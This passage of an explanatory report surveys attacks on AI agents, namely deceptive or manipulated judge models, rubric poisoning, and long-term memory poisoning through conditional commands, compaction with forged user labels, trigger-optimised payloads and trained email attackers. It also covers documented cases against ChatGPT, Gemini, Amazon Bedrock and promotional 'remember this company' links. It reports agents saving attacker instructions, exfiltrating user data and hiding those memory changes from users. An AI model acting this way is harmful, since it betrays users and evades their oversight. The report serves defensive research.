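Many systems use feedback to improve a single answer without changing the prompt. One model drafts the answer, a judge model comments on it, and the first model revises it. If the judge is malicious or has read an attacker's text, its comments can turn a good answer into a bad one.

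Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, measured how easily this happens by varying the judge's intent and knowledge. A "hypercritical" judge called every answer wrong, while a "malicious" one attacked only correct answers. Some judges could only give a stock complaint, others made up arguments, studies or statistics, and the best-equipped quoted real web pages. The same model usually served as both judge and answerer, and the researchers told the answering model to assess the criticism and change its answer only if justified.

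One round of baseless stock criticism cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. When a malicious judge cited invented studies, accuracy fell to 52.6%. The reasoning model o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering, dropped only from 97.6% to 94.6% under the same treatment. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, a malicious judge with a more conversational style cut o4-mini's accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3%. Models seem more likely to abandon a correct answer under criticism when they have less basis for it.

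Real quotations lowered accuracy the most. The researchers had an agent search the web for evidence supporting a wrong answer, and kept the 1,282 questions for which three searches in a row found some. Accuracy fell by more than half for most of the stronger models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, though o4-mini's fell less.

Some of the changed answers were reasonable. One question was which of several products can be made using petroleum. The official answer is plastic bottles, but the judge found real pages explaining that aluminium production uses a material made from crude oil. Ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy fell similarly on questions that came with a passage settling the answer. When the researchers invited models to say that a question had several valid answers, the models did so in at most 27% of cases.

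Over four rounds with a hypercritical judge, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, so the final answer depended partly on when the exchange stopped. A more capable judge also lowered accuracy more. Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.3% on ARC-Challenge when a malicious copy of itself was the judge, and 57.2% when the judge was GPT-4.1.

An agent can't ignore all criticism, because some of it is useful. GPT-4o made few mistakes on ARC-Challenge and corrected up to 71% of them after comments from a hypercritical judge. It made more mistakes on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, but corrected at most 15% of them.

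Even an honest judge can make outputs worse if it lacks the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared informed judges with "blind" ones over one round of repair. In a test of following detailed instructions, outputs met 84% of the constraints before the round, 70% after comments from a blind judge, and 88% after comments from an informed one. An attacker might therefore do damage just by keeping relevant facts out of the judge's context.

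### How attackers mislead the judge

Ming and colleagues told their judges to deceive, but a real attacker usually has to mislead an honest judge, and the easiest way to try is through the material it evaluates. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) reviews the known methods. One team used a small open model to find phrases, some only four words long, that made larger models give a text top marks whatever its quality. JudgeDeceiver, an attack from 2024, generates a string that makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer over others. It succeeded in 89 to 99% of attempts on open models. Strings prepared on Llama-3-8B also worked on GPT-4 79% of the time. These judges are old now, but the results show that an attacker can prepare a payload without access to the judge.

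Some judges accept answers with almost no content. In the worst cases, leading models of 2024 and 2025 accepted a wrong answer at least 80% of the time when it was only a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and give too little weight to the answer they were supposed to grade. A customer doesn't write the shop chatbot's answers, but can ask it to include particular words. If those words raise the score, the optimizer may add them to the prompt used for everyone.

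A false report about earlier checks might also sway a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that investigate an agent's work themselves. It gave them a message saying, without evidence, that a senior expert had already reviewed the work and reached a firm conclusion. In one example the supposed expert was right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked further and found the evidence itself. An attacker would plant the same kind of message with the wrong conclusion, hoping the judge would stop looking.

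Using several judges makes manipulation harder. In one set of tests that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, attackers got past individual defences 32 to 67% of the time, but committees of seven different models cut the success rate to as low as 10 to 19%. A committee offers less protection if all its members use the same poisoned rubric (the written scoring criteria). Researchers found that small edits to a rubric could make a judge up to 27.9% less accurate at recognising harmless answers, while it still did well on the tests meant to check it. The edits worked on judges from three model families, and independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics as better written than the originals.

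## How outside text is written into long-term memory

Unlike a ticket database, an agent's long-term memory rarely stores outside text word for word. A model selects what seems worth keeping and often rewords it, so an attacker's payload can do lasting harm only if the model keeps it and any rewording preserves its effect.

### What a memory system consists of

Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as

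M = (S, W, R)

S is the store of saved entries. W is the write function, which uses material in the context to change the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the entries. The shop's assistant might keep its notes in a text file (S), add to the file after reading the morning's comments (W), and search it when somebody asks about suppliers (R).

An agent's long-term memory can be just a set of plain text files, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes for OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. A file called MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and dated logs hold running notes. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all load files of this kind at the start of a session, and *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that they can also edit them.

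An agent can store facts, such as the shop's opening hours or the owner's preference for local suppliers. It can also store experiences, which are records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, or skills, which are steps it loads and follows whenever a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most damaging target of the three, because a poisoned procedure directs the agent's actions, while a false fact only informs its reasoning.

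Saving a claim can make it sound more certain. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. Similarly, a customer's remark that a supplier seems a bit quicker lately could become a note that the supplier is quick.

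### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and in who or what decides the content.

#### An instruction to remember

When a user tells an agent to remember an allergy, that instruction both causes the agent to save something to memory and determines what it saves. An instruction in a web page or email can have the same effect, because models don't reliably distinguish the text they read from the user's requests.

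In explicit command insertion, the attacker puts such an instruction in outside material, using words like "remember" or "from now on", or describes the content as something the user prefers. Conditional command insertion makes the write depend on the user's next reply. In one example, a document tells the agent to record an exemption from two-factor login if the user says yes. The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, and when the user happens to say yes, it saves the exemption. In Dash and colleagues' tests, agents saved conditional commands more often than explicit ones, perhaps because the user's own reply triggered the write.

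#### A policy of saving what seems relevant

Many agents have an instruction in their system prompt to save relevant or important information, so anything they read can trigger a write to memory. The model decides what to keep, often using vague criteria, as in the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined. The attacker therefore only needs text that looks useful.

One attack is policy-conformant fact injection, in which the attacker presents a false statement as ordinary knowledge. For example, a network guide might say that re-entering a password on a certain website is standard procedure. Another is false precedent insertion, in which the attacker invents a record of a past task in the format the agent uses for its own experiences. The record describes the task, the steps and a successful outcome, and one of the steps downloads a file from the attacker's address. An agent that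 saves this record may repeat the steps when it next has a similar task.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes how a poisoned email affected an agent similar to OpenClaw. The user asked the agent to catch up on six unread emails and update its memory, but let it choose what to save. Three emails contained useful details, such as a travel code. The poisoned email, about IT, said to blind-copy all outgoing emails to an archive address, which actually belonged to the attacker. The agent saved this rule in MEMORY.md alongside the useful details. In a new session, it emailed a colleague and blind-copied the attacker on the message, which contained details from all three useful emails. It also attributed the rule to a file other than MEMORY.md.

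#### Compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program around an agent shortens long sessions into summaries, a step called compaction. The program usually does this automatically when a session reaches a certain length. The summarising prompt and the model's judgement determine what the summary contains. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw silently prompts the agent to write lasting notes to its memory files, according to *Agents of Chaos*.

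An attacker can influence both when compaction happens and what the summary contains. A long document pushes the session towards its limit while the payload is still in the context. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker also repeats a claim several times in different words, because summarisers tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each compaction works on the output of the one before and can only discard more information. So if one summary leaves out where a claim came from, the next can't restore it.

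Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that several open-source coding agents discard the record of who wrote each message before the summariser starts. These agents store each message with its role, such as user or tool, but for the summary they merge the whole conversation into one piece of text, with a label like "[User]:" before each message. They don't change such labels when they appear inside a file or web page. An attacker can therefore write a line there with a fake user label, saying for instance that the user has already approved a command, and even an accurate summariser will record it among the user's instructions.

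Dabirsiaghi tested the summarising prompts and message formats of nine agents. In the five that merge the conversation, the forged approval appeared in the summary as the user's own words 87 to 100% of the time. This never happened in the four that keep the roles separate, including Codex and Gemini CLI. Their summaries sometimes included the attacker's command, but attributed it to the document. In a live test, pi, one of the five vulnerable agents, ran the attacker's code in about half the sessions, but in none of the matching sessions without the forged line. The programs could prevent the forgery by escaping the labels in outside text, because the mistake is in ordinary code that runs before any model is involved.

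Keeping the roles separate isn't enough, because the program also has to give the finished summary a role. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the program inserted the summary as a user message. If the summariser copied a stranger's sentence, that sentence therefore came back with the user's role tag.

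#### Finished tasks that become skills

Some agents save the steps of a finished task as a skill. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, may do so after it completes an unfamiliar task, recovers from an error or receives a correction from the user, if it judges the steps worth saving. In skill-procedure insertion, an attacker gets an extra step into the task, and the agent saves it with the legitimate ones.

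### Payloads with and without commands

Dash and colleagues call a payload strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, and weak-signal if it reads like ordinary information. The false password procedure is a weak-signal payload, because a reader would have to know the company's real procedure to tell that it is false. Dash and colleagues classify repeated claims as strong-signal, although each sentence might pass for a normal statement of policy.

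Fei and colleagues found that summarising models treat injected instructions and plain data very differently. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 summarised sessions containing an injected instruction, 220 of the summaries kept the attacker's account number or address, and 219 of those marked it as suspicious. The researchers then removed the instruction and gave the account as plain data, for example in a notice from a landlord. The models still kept the account, but mostly without a warning.

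A better model would help only up to a point. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any program that decides whether to allow an action, such as a payment to the account in a record, by looking only at text:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

p_L is the probability that the program allows the action when the record is legitimate, and p_A is the probability when the attacker wrote it. P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. An attacker who imitates the format and typical contents of real records brings the distance close to 0, and the program then has to accept forgeries about as often as real records. The same reasoning applies to a model that decides what to save in memory. To do better, it needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable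 record of who wrote it.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues tested their six attacks on MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, with 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other five attacks. In each case, the agent works on a task involving outside material that contains a payload, such as an email, a file or a web page. After the session, the researchers search the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it to measure the write rate. They then open a new session and ask a question related to the planted memory to see whether the agent follows it.

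The paper calls this second figure the "retrieval success rate", but it is a later-action rate because it counts what the agent does. It covers only cases where the agent had saved the payload. A separate model judged both results, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand. They tested OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Attack | Write channel | Signal | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: later-action rate if written | HERMES: write rate | HERMES: later-action rate if written |
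|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Instruction | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Instruction | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | Standing policy | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Standing policy | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
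| Poisoned skill | Finished task | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

On average, OpenClaw saved the payload in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. OpenClaw acted on saved payloads 17.40% of the time and HERMES 64.70%. The HERMES averages include poisoned skills, which OpenClaw has no channel for, but leaving them out changes those averages by less than two percentage points.

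Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES has looser rules about what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. This helps explain why it saved false facts almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. HERMES also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a saved payload is in the context whatever the user asks.

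Dash and colleagues say that OpenClaw, by contrast, retrieves a memory only when the agent runs a search. *Agents of Chaos*, however, says that OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md automatically in private sessions and leaves other notes for the agent to look up. If that was also true of the version in MPBench, OpenClaw's low later-action rate may depend partly on which file the payload was written to.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts in which the full attack succeeded. For conditional commands, this is

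HERMES: 0.760 × 0.928 ≈ 71%

OpenClaw: 0.679 × 0.138 ≈ 9%

The write rates for this attack are only eight points apart, so most of the difference arises after the payload is in memory. About 8% of explicit commands succeeded against OpenClaw, nearly the same rate as for conditional ones. OpenClaw saved explicit commands much less often than conditional ones but acted more often on those it saved. False facts almost never worked on OpenClaw, which saved about 50 of the 600 and acted on about three. On HERMES, they succeeded in roughly 27% of attempts.

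These figures come from a single model, and others may behave quite differently. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the researchers put the payload next to the user's request in a block labelled as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. A real agent would fetch the material with a tool and might not get such a warning, so the write rates could be higher in practice. But the follow-up question always concerned the subject of the payload, which probably raised the later-action rates. A model wrote the payloads from templates, whereas a real attacker could keep revising one until it worked.

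### Revised payloads and separate memory managers

In *Hidden in Memory*, revising the payload made a large difference to how well the attack worked. The researchers had one model write a payload and another explain why it failed, and repeated this until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They compared this template with a simpler attack that put the false memory in a made-up user review at the end of a document. The tests used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory.

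In one setup, the model talking to the user also saved memories with a tool. GPT-5.5 saved false memories about the user, such as their preferences and beliefs, in 4.2% of attempts with the made-up review and 99.8% with the revised template. DeepSeek V4-Pro saved them in 79.0% of attempts with the review alone, so an attacker wouldn't always need the template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved them from the review, but did so in 64.2% of attempts with the template. It saved only 6.5% of memories meant to change how an agent acts, such as which tools it uses.

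In the other arrangement, a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided what to save. The made-up review worked in at most 5.4% of attempts. With the revised template, the write rate for preferences and beliefs ranged from 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.4% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such differences are only partly due to the models' training, because GPT-5.5 saved fewer payloads when the researchers presented the documents and the memory tool in the style used for Claude or Gemini.

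*MemoryDojo* compared five memory systems and also found that how often a payload was stored depended on the system. The researchers added a payload to one tool result that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna would read. Four of the systems kept some of it in about 98 to 99% of runs. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, kept some of it in 60.75% of runs, and revising the payload raised that to 77.42%. These rates count fragments of a payload as well as complete ones, so they are not directly comparable with MPBench's. Although most runs stored at least some of the payload, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 8 to 21% of all later tasks with unrevised payloads, depending on the memory system.

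### Getting past a selective memory writer

Mem0's lower write rate suggests that extracting selected facts gives some protection. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get around this protection. The payload is meant to stay inactive until a later message contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The agent finds memories by similarity to the current message, so the trigger and the payload have to be in the same entry.

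A selective memory writer can defeat an attack that needs a trigger and its payload stored together. It may drop the trigger as meaningless, save the two as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches. AgentPoison, an older attack, simply joins the trigger and payload. On Mem0, both were in memory after 57% of its attempts against a personal assistant, 7% against a medical agent and 1% against a financial one.

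However, Mem0 and two similar systems, A-Mem and LangMem, saved false information without a trigger in 87 to 100% of attempts. Their protection therefore worked mostly against strange phrases and kept out few false claims. In the tests, the systems never retrieved these entries for the later questions, which is why the researchers wanted a trigger. The shop's attacker may not need one, because a note about a supplier's deliveries is likely to be retrieved whenever somebody asks about suppliers.

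Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a sentence in which the trigger and the payload depend on each other, so that the memory writer treats them as one fact and keeps them together. They also made the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they reword text.

The trigger also has to work with the search program. Such programs convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers searched for a trigger that makes three quantities small, which in simplified notation are

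L_name = −mean log p(name)

L_close = mean ‖E(T(τ, s)) − μ‖²

L_apart = mean max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, s)) − c‖)

τ is the trigger, s is a sample text, and T(τ, s) is the sentence that joins them. In the first line, p(name) is the probability that a name-recognition model takes the trigger for a name. E gives the embedding of a text, and μ is the average embedding of all the texts that contain the trigger. Making L_close small draws those texts together, so a later message with the trigger will resemble the poisoned entry. In the last line, c is the centre of a group of ordinary texts and δ is a minimum distance. Making L_apart small keeps the poisoned entry away from ordinary messages, so it rarely comes up without the trigger. The attacker's program changes the trigger one token at a time. It lists the replacements that would look most like a name and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum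 of the other two quantities.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 harmless memories and introduced one poisoned entry in a single turn of conversation. The write rate was 91 to 100% across the three memory systems and three types of agent. The agents then gave the attacker's answer to 77 to 95% of questions containing the trigger. In the personal assistant with Mem0, leaving out the linking sentence cut the write rate from 98% to 50%, and the agent never gave the attacker's answer. Three-token triggers worked best, because memory writers reworded longer ones more often. After 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or deleted memories, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

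The results varied much more on HERMES, where the model decides what to save. Several models, including Kimi K2.5, saved the payload and gave the attacker's answer every time. GPT-5.4 gave it 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 12%, mainly because Claude saved the payload in 20% of attempts. But when a separate system handled the memory, Claude generally relied on what was already stored and gave the attacker's answer 88% of the time.

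*Hidden in Memory* found the opposite pattern, with separate memory managers saving fewer payloads than the models did. One likely reason is that its payloads were in documents, while Wang and colleagues' attacker spoke to the agent as a user, and memory managers are meant mainly to save what users say about themselves. Wang and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to a workplace assistant whose users share one memory, where a single malicious colleague could affect everyone's answers.

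Another paper titled *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases, some of which divide a payload among several memories. For example, one memory might record that a company has two systems for releasing software, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer one's address, which belongs to the attacker. Each looks like a harmless fact, so a memory writer that checks them one at a time has little basis for rejecting any of them. Across all the cases, with no defences in place, the poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended result 55 to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

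## Memory poisoning in assistants people use

Researchers poisoned the memory of commercial assistants before most of these benchmarks existed. Their demonstrations usually show one successful attack on one product, so they are a poor guide to how often such attacks work. They are more useful for seeing how a planted memory affects an ordinary user and how companies respond to reports of these attacks.

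### ChatGPT in 2024

Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked for ways to write to it from outside. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, covers three: connected apps, uploaded images and web pages that ChatGPT opens. The memory was on by default, and ChatGPT could save to it without asking the user, so text from any of these sources could add a false fact or an instruction to it.

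Rehberger reported the false-memory problem to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, treating false memories as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, published on Embrace The Red, he showed that a web page could plant a memory that stopped ChatGPT from working for a user. The fault continued in every new chat until the user deleted the memory.

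In June he reported a more serious attack to OpenAI, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes. A web page got ChatGPT's Mac app to save an instruction to add an invisible image to its replies. The image's web address contained the user's words and sent them to the attacker. ForcedLeak later used the same method. The saved instruction was in the context of every new chat, so the attacker kept receiving whatever the user typed and ChatGPT answered.

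OpenAI had introduced a check on such web addresses in December 2023, but each app had to run the check itself, and at first only the web version did. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. This closed that route for sending data out, but a web page could still write to the memory.

Anyone who found another way to get data out could therefore use the memory again. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes a later attack in which the user shares a file with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT saves legitimate-looking instructions from the file to memory. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before answering any question. In Radware's demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data.

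### Gemini and the user's "yes"

Unlike ChatGPT, Google's Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing material from outside. In February 2025, Rehberger published a way around this protection in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Instructions in the document made Gemini write into the summary that it should save certain facts to memory if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ended by offering to tell the user more about Einstein. When Rehberger accepted, Gemini saved the facts as if he had asked it to. One of them was that he was 102 years old, and Gemini used this false memory when he later asked his age.

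Dash and colleagues' conditional commands work the same way. Gemini's protection probably failed because it depended on what Gemini was processing when it saved the memory. By then, Gemini was answering a one-word message from its own user.

An attentive user could have spotted the attack, because the condition appeared in the summary. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the saved facts. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Those ratings seem fair for a false age in a chatbot, but less so for an agent that can place orders. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that they could still affect an individual user significantly.

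He had reported the underlying technique, a command that takes effect when the user sends their next message, more than a year earlier. According to Techzine, Google responded by restricting the links that Gemini could display. This blocked the known way of sending data out, but Google did not address the delayed commands themselves. OpenAI had done much the same with ChatGPT.

### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

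The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini had to get the assistant to use its memory tool. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an agent-building service that writes to memory automatically. If the developer turns on memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the service adds the summary to the system prompt of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

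Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the service to build a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. The assistant ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default prompts. The attacker only had to send the victim a link to a page about national parks with text that a browser would not display.

The victim asked the assistant to read the page and got a normal answer about parks. Unit 42 had written the hidden text for the summariser, and it had nothing to do with the question. When the session ended, the program put the whole conversation, including the web page, between an opening tag and a closing tag. The hidden text contained a forged closing tag, then the attacker's instructions, then a forged opening tag. The forged tags made the instructions appear to be outside the conversation, where Amazon's own instructions were.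 After the forged opening tag, an invented exchange repeated the attacker's instructions to make the summary more likely to include them.

The default prompt may have made this easier, since it told the summariser never to forget any detail of the conversation. The summariser recorded the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, "validation goal". When the victim came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking. It also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its tool for reading websites, while the victim saw only the usual confirmation.

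Amazon told Unit 42 that developers can easily prevent this by turning on Guardrails, its filter for prompt attacks, which Unit 42 had left off. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and an optional check on the user's messages would stop this attack, but reports no results with either turned on. The check on messages might miss the attack, because the victim typed only a harmless request and a link. In the test, each user had a separate memory, so one poisoned page could affect only the person who had asked about it.

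### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

By early 2026, businesses were trying to write to the memory of their customers' assistants. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Most major assistants allow such links. On some sites, the prompt contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

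Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most extreme prompts were written to put a full product description into the assistant's memory. A free software package called CiteMET provides the code for the buttons, so website owners don't have to write such a prompt themselves. Microsoft found such tools advertised as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

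These figures count attempts. Microsoft notes that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and changed over time, but it did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later recommendations changed. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the emails Microsoft examined.

The milder prompts may have little effect. In Xie and colleagues' tests, payloads that tried to change an agent's preferences rarely worked, while those that altered a fact usually did. A request to remember a company as trustworthy is closer to a preference, while a product description is mostly factual claims. If the same pattern holds for consumer assistants, the long advertisements would work better.

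The buttons also get around a common defence. Developers try to train models to obey the user and distrust text from tools, but the button's prompt arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that followed its role tags perfectly would have reason to obey it. Users can see the prompt by hovering over the button or reading the assistant's input box, but someone who only wants a summary may not look.

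Microsoft also warns that an assistant's trust in a site could extend to what strangers write there. Suppose the shop's owner clicks such a button on a supplier's blog, and the agent saves the blog as a reliable source. The agent may then give more weight to a comment an attacker posted under one of the articles.

Microsoft's protections for its Copilot assistant include filters for known injection patterns, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Separating outside content probably helps little here, because the prompt enters as user input.

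### One email to a personal agent

All of these attacks require someone to click a button, open a link or upload a document. An agent that reads its owner's email can be attacked without that step, because anyone who knows the address can send it text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker could do with a single email and without seeing the agent's response.

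The email had to do three things. It had to get a false memory saved, keep the agent from mentioning this to the user, and change what the agent did in a later session. The researchers trained a language model, MemGhost, to write such emails. It practised on an imitation agent, and received a reward that in simplified notation is

R = R_write × (R_hidden + λ)

R_write is 0 if the agent's memory did not change. Otherwise it is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent adopted the false memory. The researchers multiplied that rating by 0.2 if the agent saved the memory somewhere it would have to search, which taught MemGhost to aim for files that load in every session. R_hidden rates how well the agent's visible reply concealed the change. λ is a small constant. Early in training, the agent often announced what it had saved, so R_hidden was 0. Without λ, MemGhost would have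 received no reward for these attempts and could not have learned which ones wrote to memory well.

The researchers then tested it on 56 cases that were not in its training data. They ran a real mail server and put one malicious email among ordinary ones in each inbox. The agent checked the mail either because the user asked or on a schedule in the background. In a new session, the user asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. The main agents were OpenClaw and one built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit. In the table, "hidden" is the share of all cases in which the agent's reply showed no sign of the attack, and "full attack" is the share in which all three steps succeeded.

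| Model | Background: write rate | Background: hidden | Background: full attack | On request: write rate | On request: hidden | On request: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
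| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

The later-action rate, counted over all cases, was 71 to 91% in the background and 48 to 89% on request. It was noticeably lower for memories that would weaken the user's computer security, which the models saved as often as the others but sometimes declined to act on.

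On the stronger models, most of the attack's success came from training. When plainly instructed to save something silently, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved it to memory, although Grok 4.1 Fast did in 87.5% of background runs. The researchers also tried revising each email through trial and error on the imitation agent. In a sample of 20 cases, the full attack then succeeded in 40% of background runs on GPT-5.4 but still never on Sonnet 4.6. A developer who tested an agent only with simple payloads could conclude that it was safe. All six models now have successors that may resist these emails better, but an attacker could train a new MemGhost against them.

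The high later-action rates depend partly on how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They put each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's files, kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour as intended, and drew the 56 test cases from those. An attacker who didn't test a false memory first would probably succeed less often.

The emails also worked on agents that MemGhost had not been trained on. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the full attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw, another personal agent, and 82.1% on HERMES. When the researchers replaced the memory files of OpenClaw and HERMES with Mem0, it succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both, even though the agent then had to retrieve the false memory from a database.

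#### What the user sees

When the agent ran at the user's request, the attack usually failed because the agent revealed it. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory almost every time, but it tended to print its reasoning in its replies, so the user could see what had happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack is harder to notice when an agent is trained to work quietly. Background runs also help the attacker, because many agents then message the user only when something meets a condition the user has set.

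In one countermeasure, the user asked the agent what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this cut the full attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so asking helps only if the user reads the answer and deletes the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the attack out of its answer in a quarter of cases. A filter that inspected each email before the agent read it did worse, missing about 92% of MemGhost's emails.

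### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks except the promotional links. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), a November article for IT Pro, says researchers are warning about memory poisoning and cites the security company Forcepoint. In August, Forcepoint warned that an agent might trust false facts weeks after reading them, which TechRadar covered in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Forcepoint's warning is a threat model, or an analysis of what attackers could do, and does not document attacks on customers.

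Criminals attacked programmers and their AI tools during 2026, but mainly with ordinary malware. In the TrapDoor campaign, which began on 22 May, attackers published more than 34 malicious packages on three public code registries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the packages steal passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers, including those who work on AI. Malware with a developer's permissions could also poison a coding agent's later sessions by editing the instruction files that the agent loads. But the packages' own code can carry out the thefts without any agent acting on planted text.

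The Miasma worm resembles memory poisoning because its changes stay in a project and take effect later, but the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model of anything. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the worm added a command to configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and four other programming tools. The tools run the command automatically when a developer opens the project's folder or installs the software the project needs.

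DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, a Romanian summary of Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026, describes a group called TeamPCP that altered the descriptive data of open-source packages so that coding assistants would recommend malicious code to programmers. The group planted this text in the packages' data, not in the assistants' memory.

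A case from October comes closer because it involved a stored payload meant for a real agent. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the security company Forever Security found a file of instructions in a Downloads folder, written to get Codex to install a malicious package. The case resembles attacks on tickets and error reports more than attacks on memory, because the attacker left the text in an ordinary folder and the agent did not have to save anything.

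The lack of confirmed criminal cases is weaker evidence that such crimes aren't happening than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. Someone whose agent has read one of MemGhost's emails may see a normal reply, then weeks later may get bad advice with no obvious connection to the email. But criminals who can already run code on a programmer's computer gain little from a false memory that the agent might ignore. The companies behind the buttons have no such access to their customers' computers, and they can profit even if only a few assistants remember them.

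## Poisoned experiences and learned skills

The false memories planted in ChatGPT, Gemini and the personal agents were mostly factual claims or instructions. Some agents also save records of their own work and use them to do better on later tasks. An attacker who influences that work can change what the agent learns from it, sometimes without stating the false lesson anywhere.

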